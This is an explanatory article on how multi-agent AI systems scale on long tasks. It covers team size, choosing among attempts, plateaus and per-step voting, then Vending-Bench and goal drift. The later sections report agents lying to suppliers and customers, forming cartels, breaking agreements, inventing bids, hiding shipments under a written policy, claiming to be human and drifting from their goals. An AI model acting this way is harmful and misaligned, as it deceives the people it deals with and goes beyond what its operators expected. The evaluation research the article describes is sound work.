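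Cursor's early browser agents had to lock and unlock a shared file themselves. A database handles the locking automatically through transactions. If two agents try to claim a task at once, the database can accept one claim and reject the other. Martin adds that Claude could already use such a database.

Anthropic gave the team one lead and 999 helpers. In the prompt, it told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask about anything unclear. The agents had to decide everything else about their organisation. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, about one every hour and a half if evenly spaced, each encouraging it to continue. Such reminders address the early stopping seen in many long runs.

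A single lead can't read detailed reports from 999 helpers. Cursor reduces this problem by using layers of planners. In the Fermat run, the database probably replaced much of the lead's supervision, since helpers could use it to claim tasks and read each other's notes without going through the lead.

### Where the ninefold speed-up came from

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
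| Model | internal, comparable to Fable 5.1 | early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph | one lead, a database and Git |
| Human direction during the run | occasional priorities | none |
| Formal starting material | goal statement, parts of earlier attempts, files from other projects | 60 statements, their definitions, 47 proved lemmas |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
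| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The November team finished about nine times as fast because it needed only a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour instead of 23 million.

Extra agents can readily explain the higher rate but probably not the lower total, since teams usually use more tokens than single agents. Team size does not explain all of the threefold increase in rate either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models write up to 30% faster than their predecessors. If the versions used in these runs were also 30% faster, extra agents would account for a factor of about 2.3. The team was at least ten times as large as in August, so each agent wrote much less per hour on average. Many agents may have spent long periods waiting for Lean to compile or for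 a task to do.

The starting material probably explains part of the drop in tokens. In August the agents had to find their own milestones, state them precisely and discover which statements were false. In November they received 59 milestones, which Anthropic had listed after seeing one route succeed. The number of proved lemmas, 47 compared with 29,511 theorems, doesn't show how much work they saved, because a single lemma can rest on thousands of others.

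The list of milestones also partly replaced Prove2Me, because it gave every agent the same correct targets. The rerun therefore shows that agents with a good outline can keep track of an enormous proof without a specialised platform. It doesn't show that they could have done so in August, or that they could now produce the outline themselves.

A better model and less duplication could both have shortened the proof. But removing the generated boilerplate and copied lines from the August proof would still leave about eight million lines, over four times as many as in the new one. Most of the difference must therefore have other causes, such as more direct arguments, better reuse of general lemmas, or the material the team received at the start.

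The shorter run was also cheaper, at least for output tokens. The Next Web estimates that the August output tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, the November output tokens would cost about $80,000. Neither figure includes input tokens, which could add a lot when 1,000 agents repeatedly process their own records and each other's notes.

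Other formalization projects give further reason to doubt that the number of agents was decisive. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 formalized a combinatorics textbook in a week, producing 130,000 lines at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents running newer models wrote 151,000 lines for a different textbook in 13 days, only about twice as long, using two subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. The books differ in difficulty, and the subscription price doesn't reflect how much computing the agents used. The models and the platform also both changed, so the comparison can't show which of them helped more.

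To measure how team size affected the Fermat proof, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same 60 statements and tools and vary only the number of agents. Researchers have done this with much smaller teams. If 100 agents finished in two days, most of the other 900 would have added little.

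## Experiments on how to divide a fixed budget among agents

Suppose a developer can run 100 agents on one task for 12 hours. The agents could work separately, form one team, or split into ten teams of ten. Wang and colleagues compared these options using the same model and working time, so only the grouping differed. The Fermat proofs and Cursor's databases did not allow such a comparison. The ten small teams usually did best, but this depends on having a grader that can pick out the best result.

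### One budget, three groupings

The model was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Each agent had its own sandbox and context window. Members of a team also shared a forum where they could post notes and read each other's, but had no lead agent or assigned roles. A team's score was the best result any member submitted.

The tasks came from six benchmarks, and on most of them an agent could have its work graded repeatedly during the run. Agents had six hours for the browser exploit and 12 hours for each of the other tasks. The table gives each group's best score. The scales differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

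| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten | Gain from teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer underground structure from gravity data | 33.1 | 34.6 | +4.6% |
| Find the source of groundwater contamination | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22.1% |
| Classify the nodes of a network | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17.0% |
| Place advertisements on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 | +0.7% |
| Fill the gaps in an unfinished Lean proof | 19.0 | 54.8 | +187.7% |
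| Balance the load when running a large model | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9.2% |
| Choose which data to label for training | 0.560 | 0.550 | −1.6% |
| Exploit a browser vulnerability | 6.00 | 7.00 | +16.7% |
| Speed up an attention layer | 11.83 | 16.54 | +39.8% |
| Speed up text generation | 2.36 | 2.16 | −7.9% |
| Speed up an image network | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32.5% |
| Design a stiff beam | 11.50 | 11.70 | +1.7% |

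Teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The Lean task accounts for more than half of that average gain, and the mean gain on the other eleven is about 12%. The result for any single task is uncertain because the researchers ran only ten or eleven teams per task, so one lucky team could decide a close result. With a budget of 50 agents, they could average over many different selections of five teams, and the teams won on 11 tasks.

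Wang and colleagues tried single teams of 100 agents on only four tasks, partly because one such team could occupy 140 high-end graphics processors at once. Ten teams of ten beat the large team on all four, by 8% to 30%. Going from 64 to 100 agents lowered the team's score every time, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. This evidence is weaker because there were at most two teams of 100 per task. The forum's index also showed these teams only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones, so a better forum might have helped them. Ten is not always the best team size, since two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100 on the network task.

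The forum posts suggest that large teams disappoint because agents copy each other. Agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, and good solutions spread fast. In one team of nine, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying lets a small team build on its best idea, but it can also lead a hundred agents to the same approach, while ten separate teams can follow ten different ones. Teams with a lead agent instead of a forum did worse than separate agents on all three tasks in that comparison, perhaps because these tasks don't divide into parts as neatly as Kim and colleagues' financial analysis did.

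With a budget of only ten agents, sharing made less difference. One team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. The average gain was 10%, but only about 3% without the Lean task.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from sharing. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 unfamiliar games without instructions and had to work out the rules and the goal. A team of five finished 8.0% of its games, as many as the best of 33 separate agents would. Matching the team would therefore take 6.6 times as many agents, but only about 4.9 times as many tokens, because the team's members wrote more than separate agents did.

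All the team's successes came from four games. On one of them, separate agents failed in all 64 attempts while the team succeeded in 65% of its runs, which is strong evidence that sharing can do more than add attempts. The figure of 33 is less certain because, judging by the published rates, it depends heavily on two other games, each of which separate agents finished only once in 64 attempts. A second success on either game would have changed the figure noticeably.

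### Mean, spread and number of attempts

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of best-of-N. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected best of N independent attempts is

Expected best = μ + σ · a_N

Here μ is the mean score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, and a_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. a_N is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so the first ten attempts add more than the next ninety.

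An "attempt" can be one agent or a whole team, so a budget of 100 agents allows 100 solo attempts or ten attempts by teams of ten. In the invented example below, collaboration raises the mean but reduces the spread.

| Invented example, budget of 100 agents | Mean | Spread | Attempts | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 40 | 8 | 100 | 40 + 8 × 2.51 = 60.1 |
| Ten teams of ten | 55 | 6 | 10 | 55 + 6 × 1.54 = 64.2 |
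| One team of 100 | 58 | any | 1 | 58 |

Separate agents gain 20 points from choosing the best of many attempts but start from a low mean. The large team has the highest mean but produces only one result, so it gains nothing from selection. The ten small teams keep most of the higher mean and still gain 9 points from choosing the best. Giving the separate agents ten times the budget would raise their expected best to only 65.9, slightly more than the small teams reach with 100 agents.

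By the same arithmetic, if teams and single agents have equal spreads, a team of ten is worth using at a budget of 20 agents only if its mean is at least 1.30 standard deviations above a single agent's. The required advantage falls to 0.97 at 100 agents and 0.73 at 1,000. Larger budgets therefore favour teams, because adding more separate agents brings diminishing gains.

The formula works well on the network task. One agent averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and one team of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. From these figures, the formula predicts 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 92.1 for the best of ten teams, close to the measured 81.5 and 95.1. It fails badly on the advertisement task, where it predicts 106.9 for the best of 100 agents. The measured score was 77.3, and scores can't exceed 100. Some agents had failed outright, and their low scores widened the spread. The formula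 predicts higher top scores when the spread is wider, even if low scores caused the widening. It picks the right winner on 9 of 12 tasks. It explains well why grouping matters, but it is too crude to replace a few trial runs.

It also suggests that teams should help less when the model is already good at a task, because a single agent's mean score is then high, with little room above it. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams stayed ahead on three tasks, one of them by only 2% at the full budget, and tied with separate agents on three others. Separate agents led slightly on the Lean proof, where teams had helped Qwen most, and led on the browser exploit until both groups reached the maximum score. The 27% average therefore applies to a small model working on tasks that are hard for it.

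### A small model's teams against a frontier model

A developer with a fixed amount of money can also buy fewer runs of a better model. Wang and colleagues priced a 12-hour run of one Qwen agent at about $18 of processor time, or about $182 for a team of ten. The team's $182 would buy one or two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model.

Eight tasks had at least five GPT-5.6 Sol runs for comparison. For the price of five such runs, the Qwen teams did better on four of the eight. On the Lean proof, eight teams reached 52.0 and five GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 47.9, although a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent beats a single team. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were usually high but varied little between runs, so buying more runs added little. It stayed ahead on groundwater, advertisements and the attention layer, and narrowly on load balancing.

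The result depends on how Qwen's cost is calculated. Qwen wins on six of the eight tasks if its cost is based on list prices for tokens instead of processor time. The experiment shows that many cheap agents can sometimes replace a few expensive ones, but it did not test teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, so it does not show that a small model is the best one to build teams from.

### Choosing an answer without a grader

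This assumes that someone can identify the best result. In the invented example, a developer who had to pick a result at random would expect the mean score, which is 40 for the separate agents, 55 for the small teams and 58 for the team of 100, so the large team would be the best choice. The teams' means would probably also fall without scores, since members use them to decide whose ideas to build on.

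Park and colleagues saw signs of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where feedback during a run doesn't reliably show which partial solution is better. Teams of two agents did better than a single agent, but no better than two agents working separately when success by either one counted.

Li and colleagues measured the difference between producing a right answer and recognising it, which they call the verification gap. When they ran each agent four times instead of once, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt rose by roughly half. They then tried three ways of choosing among the attempts: having the agent judge each of its own attempts separately, having it compare them in pairs, and taking a majority vote. All three succeeded on fewer tasks than had a correct attempt, and some got worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally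 did worse than models judging their own work, and it sometimes rejected a correct answer when there was only one to consider. Li and colleagues suspect that models find their own reasoning easier to follow.

A better judge can close much of the gap on some tasks. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) present AggAgent, an agent that investigates the finished attempts before it answers. It first compares the final answers to see where the attempts disagree. It then searches the records for key terms and reads selected steps to check whether the evidence supports each claim. It can also combine findings from several attempts. Reading selectively keeps the extra cost to 5.7% of the cost of eight attempts, compared with 41% for summarizing every record first.

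The table shows the results with a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on two benchmarks: BrowseComp, which requires searching for obscure facts, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

| Eight attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 27% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 33% | 26% |
| The attempt with the highest stated confidence | 51% | 31% |
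| AggAgent | 56% | 37% |
| At least one attempt correct | 59% | 51% |

AggAgent recovered about 90% of the possible gain on BrowseComp but only about half on the exam. One likely reason is that a source can confirm an obscure fact once it is found, whereas judging an expert's argument can be as hard as making it. Majority voting did poorly on both. On a hard search, most attempts fail, and the correct answer may appear only once or twice.

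Choosing the best attempt is also difficult for code when the hidden tests are unavailable. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) compares ways of choosing among eight attempts to fix a software problem. With one model, the best existing method closed 27% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one, and the paper's own method closed 51%. With a second model, the figures were 35% and 49%. In the invented example, the small teams overtake the team of 100 once the selector captures about a third of the possible gain. The two options would therefore be nearly tied with the older method, while the small teams would do better with the newer one.

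The newer method can also judge attempts before they finish. With one of the models, it made better choices from only the first 20 steps than the best existing method made from complete attempts, and it used 85% fewer tokens. Early judgment works because these agents correct small mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, but rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a problem.

### Plateaus and stalls in long runs

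A single run tends to stick with its early approach, which is a reason to start new runs instead of extending it. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that the average score of 101 agents rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. When two separate agents worked six hours each, for the same total time, the better of the two averaged 57.6. A team of two did no better, at 57.4, so the gain on this task came from the second attempt and not from sharing.

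*EdgeBench* seems to contradict this, since its continuous twelve-hour runs beat the best of six two-hour runs. But two hours may be too short to make much progress on a difficult task, while the Qwen agents had apparently done most of what they could by hour six. Wang and colleagues also tested only one task in this way. In a smaller *EdgeBench* test with two models and 18 tasks, the average score kept following an S-shaped curve over 72 hours. The ByteDance researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of parts, where solving one part makes its neighbours easier. Progress speeds up as solved parts accumulate, then slows as fewer unsolved ones remain.

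Without a grader to preserve the best result, a run can level off much sooner. Li and colleagues define a plateau as the point beyond which a larger text budget no longer brings a statistically significant gain. Qwen3-235B reached it at 112,000 tokens on search tasks. Having the agent summarize its progress, or giving it GPT-5's criticism, raised some scores, but accuracy still flattened or fell. Agents started from scratch at each budget, so some of the right answers they lost at larger budgets were lost by chance.

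A flattening score is hard to interpret, since the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first. *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon* (Mang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares long runs with repeated sampling. If competitors only make independent attempts, the best of k attempts beats the best of j with probability k / (k + j). A competitor with twice as many attempts therefore wins two times out of three, a lead of about 120 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should gain more than 120 points per doubling, and one that is stuck will gain less.

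They applied the test to a two-week programming contest from 2022, in which contestants drew rectangles on a grid to get the highest score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved quickly for a few hours, then levelled off within 24 hours and fell below the repeated-sampling line. The best human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days and finished far ahead. The comparison favours the humans, because the researchers selected them by final rank, which makes late improvers more likely to be included, and gave the agents one day instead of fourteen. The finding that the agents fell below their own line doesn't depend on the human scores, but it comes from five runs per model in one contest. Zheng and colleagues cite a later paper by the same group, *When Agents Slow Down*, for the more general finding that continuing a long session eventually gains less than making independent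 attempts.

A harness still has to decide what to do with a run that has stopped improving. To inform that decision, Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment. They used their 665 runs on AutoLab, another group's set of research and engineering tasks, and 724 public runs from FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Both task sets keep the best graded submission.

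How long a run has stalled helps predict when it will next improve. On FrontierSWE, each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement cut the odds of another in the next step by 26%. On AutoLab the cut was 8%, too small to distinguish clearly from no effect. The length of the stall did not predict the size of the next improvement, which depended on how far the run's score was below what other runs reached on the task. A run ten points further behind made an improvement 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

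For example, two runs had each used 35% of their time and gone equally long without improving. The run with 65 points at that stage later gained 22.7 more, and the run with 91 gained 1.0. A rule that stops any run after a fixed time without improvement would have ended both.

Zheng and colleagues tested such rules by replaying the recorded runs. Starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit early, and keeping the better result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Restarting stalled runs as well scored 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 lower on FrontierSWE than restarting only after an agent quit. Even when an AutoLab run had gone 30% of the budget without improving, continuing it scored 6.2 points higher than giving the same time to a new run. The network task, where a second attempt was clearly the better use of time, may therefore not be typical.

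The best rule used headroom, which it estimated from other models' scores on the same task. At half the usual time budget, it scored 5.9 and 5.4 points above the best simpler rule. But those scores exist only if other models have already attempted the task, so the rule would not help with a new research problem. The replay results also depend on agents behaving the same way when a harness manages their time differently, which only live runs could confirm.

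Part of the apparent plateau comes from agents stopping before their time runs out. On AutoLab, runs that had already ended account for 28% of the slowdown in the average score. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh of seven models by improvement over the allotted time, but first and second by improvement per hour worked.

### Voting on every step

In most of these experiments, the system chooses between complete results. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead had agents vote on every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models working alone had begun to fail beyond five or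 six disks.

MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which sees only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next agent. It discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, because these tend to come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong.

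If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), then a vote that requires a lead of k is right with probability

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, a run of a million steps without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing the run without an error, and requiring a lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

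The real run used OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini model and made no errors. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which was nearly true, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. Without the rule for discarding suspicious answers, the same mistake appeared in the first two votes more often than chance would predict.

Voting becomes impractical when the pieces are large. If each agent made 1,000 moves and got 1% of them wrong, two agents' sequences would almost never match, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold. Voting works here, though it helped little on BrowseComp, because a single move has only a few possible answers and the model nearly always gives the right one.

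Few real tasks can be split into such pieces. The prompt told every agent how to solve the puzzle, so the agents didn't have to find a method, and an ordinary program could have produced the moves. The number of steps was known in advance, and each agent needed only a short list of disk positions from the one before. A programmer fixing a bug usually doesn't know the steps beforehand, and the right change may depend on thousands of lines of code. Two correct fixes can also look completely different, so counting identical answers would not work. When a model consistently misinterprets a problem, as GPT-5 apparently did on some of METR's tasks, voting selects the wrong answer.

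Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not whether they had the insight to make one. In early experiments, agents voted on how to split up multiplications of large numbers, with promising results, but multiplication also has a known method. The August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to real work, because the agents had to find the pieces themselves, and Lean's checks made voting unnecessary.

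## Vending-Bench and how an agent's conduct changes over a long run

Each of MAKER's agents made one move and then stopped, so it had little chance to lose track of its goal. An agent that runs a business has to keep pursuing its goal through thousands of actions, some of which have effects only days later. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built a benchmark around a simple business, a vending machine.

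A long run can go wrong in three ways. The agent's actions can stop serving any goal. The agent can drift, still acting sensibly but towards a different goal. Or it can pursue the right goal so single-mindedly that it ignores limits its employer took for granted.

### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, emails them to ask what they sell, and places orders. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. The goods arrive a few days later. A sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker or a robot, then stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

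Each day, a formula determines how many of each item customers buy. It starts from a normal level of sales and adjusts for price, weekday, month, weather and the variety on offer, then adds random noise. None of the agent's jobs is hard, but it has to keep doing all of them for months.

In most runs the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record. To make up for this, it could save notes in a scratchpad, in a store of labelled entries or in a searchable database. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, usually about 25 million tokens and 5 to 10 hours of real time. It ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, counted as its cash plus its unsold goods at the wholesale price.

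### The breakdowns of early 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first tests, averaged $2,218 over five runs but sold nothing in at least one of them. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours.

Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake about a delivery. The agent read the delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed the goods would be there that morning, although they could come later in the day. When it told the sub-agent to stock them, the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again, but the agent often invented a crisis to explain the error.

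In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided the business had failed, announced its closure, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku believed a supplier had cheated it and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using the format needed to carry them out, so it took no action for about 1,300 messages.

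Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. After hundreds of messages in which it did nothing useful, it started writing a story about itself. In the story it noticed that the delivery email had come after its attempt to stock the machine, and it went back to selling.

Limited memory is an obvious possible reason for an agent to stop selling, so Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day it stopped selling.

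| Model | Average net worth | Day memory filled (average) | Day sales stopped (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 57 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 111 | 25 |

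The correlation between the two dates is only 0.17, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context can't be the whole explanation. The low correlation is weak support for this because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests they come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, since an agent that does little each day will take more simulated days to reach either point.

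Changing the size of the memory is a better test. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, and its performance also declined over time when its memory held only 10,000 tokens, far less than the model can read at once. So too much text in the context window was not the main problem. Forgetting could still have contributed, because once the memory is full, each new message displaces an old one.

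### A full year, with competitors

By 2026 the best models could keep the business going for much longer. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. Inc. reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended the year with about $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,017. Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. That is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a person with a strong strategy could make.

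Agents can still lose track of what they are doing over a long run, though less dramatically. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes with names such as biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

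Andon Labs suspects that too much reasoning hurt Opus 4.8's performance. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context filled up sooner and the harness compacted it more than twice as often. With less reasoning it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. The extra test-time compute plausibly made the long run worse, but Andon Labs didn't vary the number of compactions separately from the amount of reasoning.

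Other models did well but behaved badly. Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and to customers about refunds. Futurism reports that in the Arena version, where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

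Opus 5 soon became the worst offender. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week. It also set up a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 invented rival bids from suppliers and ignored requests for refunds.

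Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of the three new models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms a supplier had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428 and won three of the four Arena games, kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In a long run, a written policy like this may be worse than a single lie, because an agent can keep following it after compaction has removed the reasoning behind it.

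Dishonest agents don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in its Arena games, yet it finished last, behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never accepted a price-fixing offer. A score based only on money can't distinguish good management from successful cheating. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark that covers several vending sites, also grades separate parts of the job, because final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

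### Anthropic's real shop

For Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

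The blazer episode resembles the breakdowns in the simulation. The tungsten sales are closer to drift, since Claudius still acted sensibly if its aim was to please the customer. The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed this weakness, because simulated customers who follow a demand formula can't put that kind of pressure on the agent.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that manipulation by customers and legal problems remained. The improvement can't be credited to the models alone, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up. Results elsewhere have been mixed. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon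 Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs before a GPT model replaced it.

### Measuring drift

When an agent runs a shop, too many things influence it at once to tell whether its goal has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied goal changes using a simulated stock-trading job in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They stated the agent's goal in its instructions, exposed it to a competing goal, and compared its choices with those of an agent that faced no competing goal.

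They created the pressure in two ways. In some runs, the environment pushed the agent towards the second goal, for example through messages urging it to change course. In others, the agent first had to pursue the second goal as a means to the first. For example, an agent might have to earn money before it can spend any on cutting emissions, and it has drifted if it keeps chasing profit after it has earned enough.

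Every model drifted to some degree, and more so in long runs that required it to adapt. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Further experiments suggested that agents drifted because, as the record of their actions grew, they became more inclined to continue the pattern, even when their instructions called for something else. On this explanation, an agent can drift without acquiring a new goal, because a hundred profitable trades in its context can outweigh one sentence of instructions at the beginning.

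*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reused the same software with newer models. These mostly resisted the direct pressure, but many drifted when they had to continue a weaker agent's record that had already gone off course. This matters for long projects in which one session or model takes over from another. A handover note that restates the original goal and omits most of the old actions might reduce the risk, whereas keeping the full record could preserve the drift along with the useful details.

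### Do longer runs make failures more random?

An agent that has lost the thread fails differently from one that has drifted, because its mistakes don't point in any consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this difference into a measurement. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. In its simplest form, with squared errors, the measure is

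Incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

An agent that always orders 20 cans too many has an incoherence of 0, while one whose orders vary widely but are right on average has an incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on every task and leading model they tested. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to remove the problem. The growing incoherence suggests that a very long run is more likely to end in confusion than in the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

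An important limitation of this measure is that incoherence can rise when an agent becomes less biased, even if it is no more erratic. In an invented example, one agent's orders have a bias of 8 cans and a standard deviation of 6, so its squared error is 64 + 36 = 100 and its incoherence is 36%. A better agent has the same standard deviation but a bias of only 3 cans. Its squared error is lower, at 9 + 36 = 45, but its incoherence is higher, at 80%.

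Incoherence is also a poor measure of harm. An agent that invents a rival bid in every negotiation is more coherent than one that does so in half of them, but less honest. If models reason longest about the questions they find hardest, some of the link between reasoning length and incoherence may come from difficulty, unless the researchers hold it constant.

### What better models fix and what they may worsen

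Better models have helped most with agents losing track of what they are doing. In early 2025, a misunderstood delivery could end a run within weeks, while the leading agents of 2026 keep a business profitable for a simulated year. A newer model can still be worse at this than an older one, as Opus 4.8 was. Agents also appear to drift less under direct pressure, but this progress is less secure because newer models tend to continue another agent's drift.

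Single-mindedness is the problem that may get worse as agents become more capable. A more capable agent could maintain a cartel, which an agent that loses track of deliveries can't do, and a better negotiator can tell more convincing lies. Failure can also make misconduct more likely. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated small businesses run by agents and found that losses could change which tools the agents chose, often towards harmful ones such as dark-web activities. Many of the businesses went bankrupt.

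Conduct has varied between models rather than getting steadily worse as ability grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on ethical grounds to collude. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cheated, Opus 4.8 mostly did not, and the later Fable 5 did. In Andon Labs' other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. These differences between models from one company suggest that training affects conduct more than ability does. Vending-Bench also rewards agents only for making money, so it shows how they act when nobody has told them how much weight to give honesty.

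It is also unclear how much of the cheating comes from the length of the run, since an agent might deceive its suppliers from the first week. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare how often agents deceive early and late in the same runs, and separate the effect of time from that of falling profits or new competitors.

### When the agent knows it is a simulation

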